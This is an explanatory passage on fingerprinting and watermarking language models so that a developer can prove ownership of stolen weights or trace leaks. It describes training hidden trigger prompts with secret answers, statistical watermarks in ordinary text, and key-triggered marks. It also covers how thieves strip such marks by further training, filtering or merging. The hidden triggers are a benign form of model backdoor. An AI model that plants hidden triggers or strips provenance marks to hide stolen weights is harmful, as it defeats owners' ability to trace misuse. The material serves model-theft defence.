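A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give odd answers to a few secret prompts. For example, it might always respond to a nonsense phrase with the name of a particular river. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answer, and an investigator who knows the prompts can test any model they can send them to.

These marks can fade. *FPEdit* (2025) explains that further training changes weights throughout the model and can overwrite the link between a prompt and its answer. A thief who runs the model as a service can also filter out strange answers.

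In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) spread the mark through ordinary text instead. They train the model to leave a statistical pattern in its answers to one kind of prompt, such as anything in French. In a simplified version, the model would slightly favour words from a secret half of the dictionary. An unrelated model would use about 200 such words in a 400-word answer. If word choices were independent, its chance of using 250 or more would be less than one in a million. Gloaguen and colleagues report that their mark survived common changes to the model, including further training and compression.

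*iSeal* (2025) describes a mark that only someone with a secret key can trigger. Its designers compared 100 answers from the model before and after adding the mark, to make sure they wouldn't falsely claim an unmarked model. They also trained the marked model further on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and found that the mark lasted about as well as an earlier type. Finally, they tried three guessed keys, because someone who guessed the key might remove the mark or claim the model as their own.

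A thief can add his own mark to a stolen model and then falsely claim to own it. In *Steganographic Passport*, Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in image models by tying the weights to a hash of a secret picture that only the owner has. A simpler precaution would be for the owner to give an outside body a dated commitment to the secret prompts and answers before anyone else receives the model.

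Marks could also help find the source of a leak. If Meta had put a different mark in each researcher's copy of LLaMA, the leaked file might have pointed to one of them. But *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attackers can try to remove marks by merging models. Marks also can't help with a checkpoint that someone stole before the developer added them.

### Copies that stay private

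If a developer has never released or shared its weights, a reliable match between them and a derived model proves that the developer has lost sole possession, however good its records are. The match doesn't show when the weights left the developer's custody or how many other copies exist. The developer would still need access logs or a confession to find out who took them.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one, because each of these tests needs either a file to compare or a model to query, and a thief who runs the model privately makes neither available.
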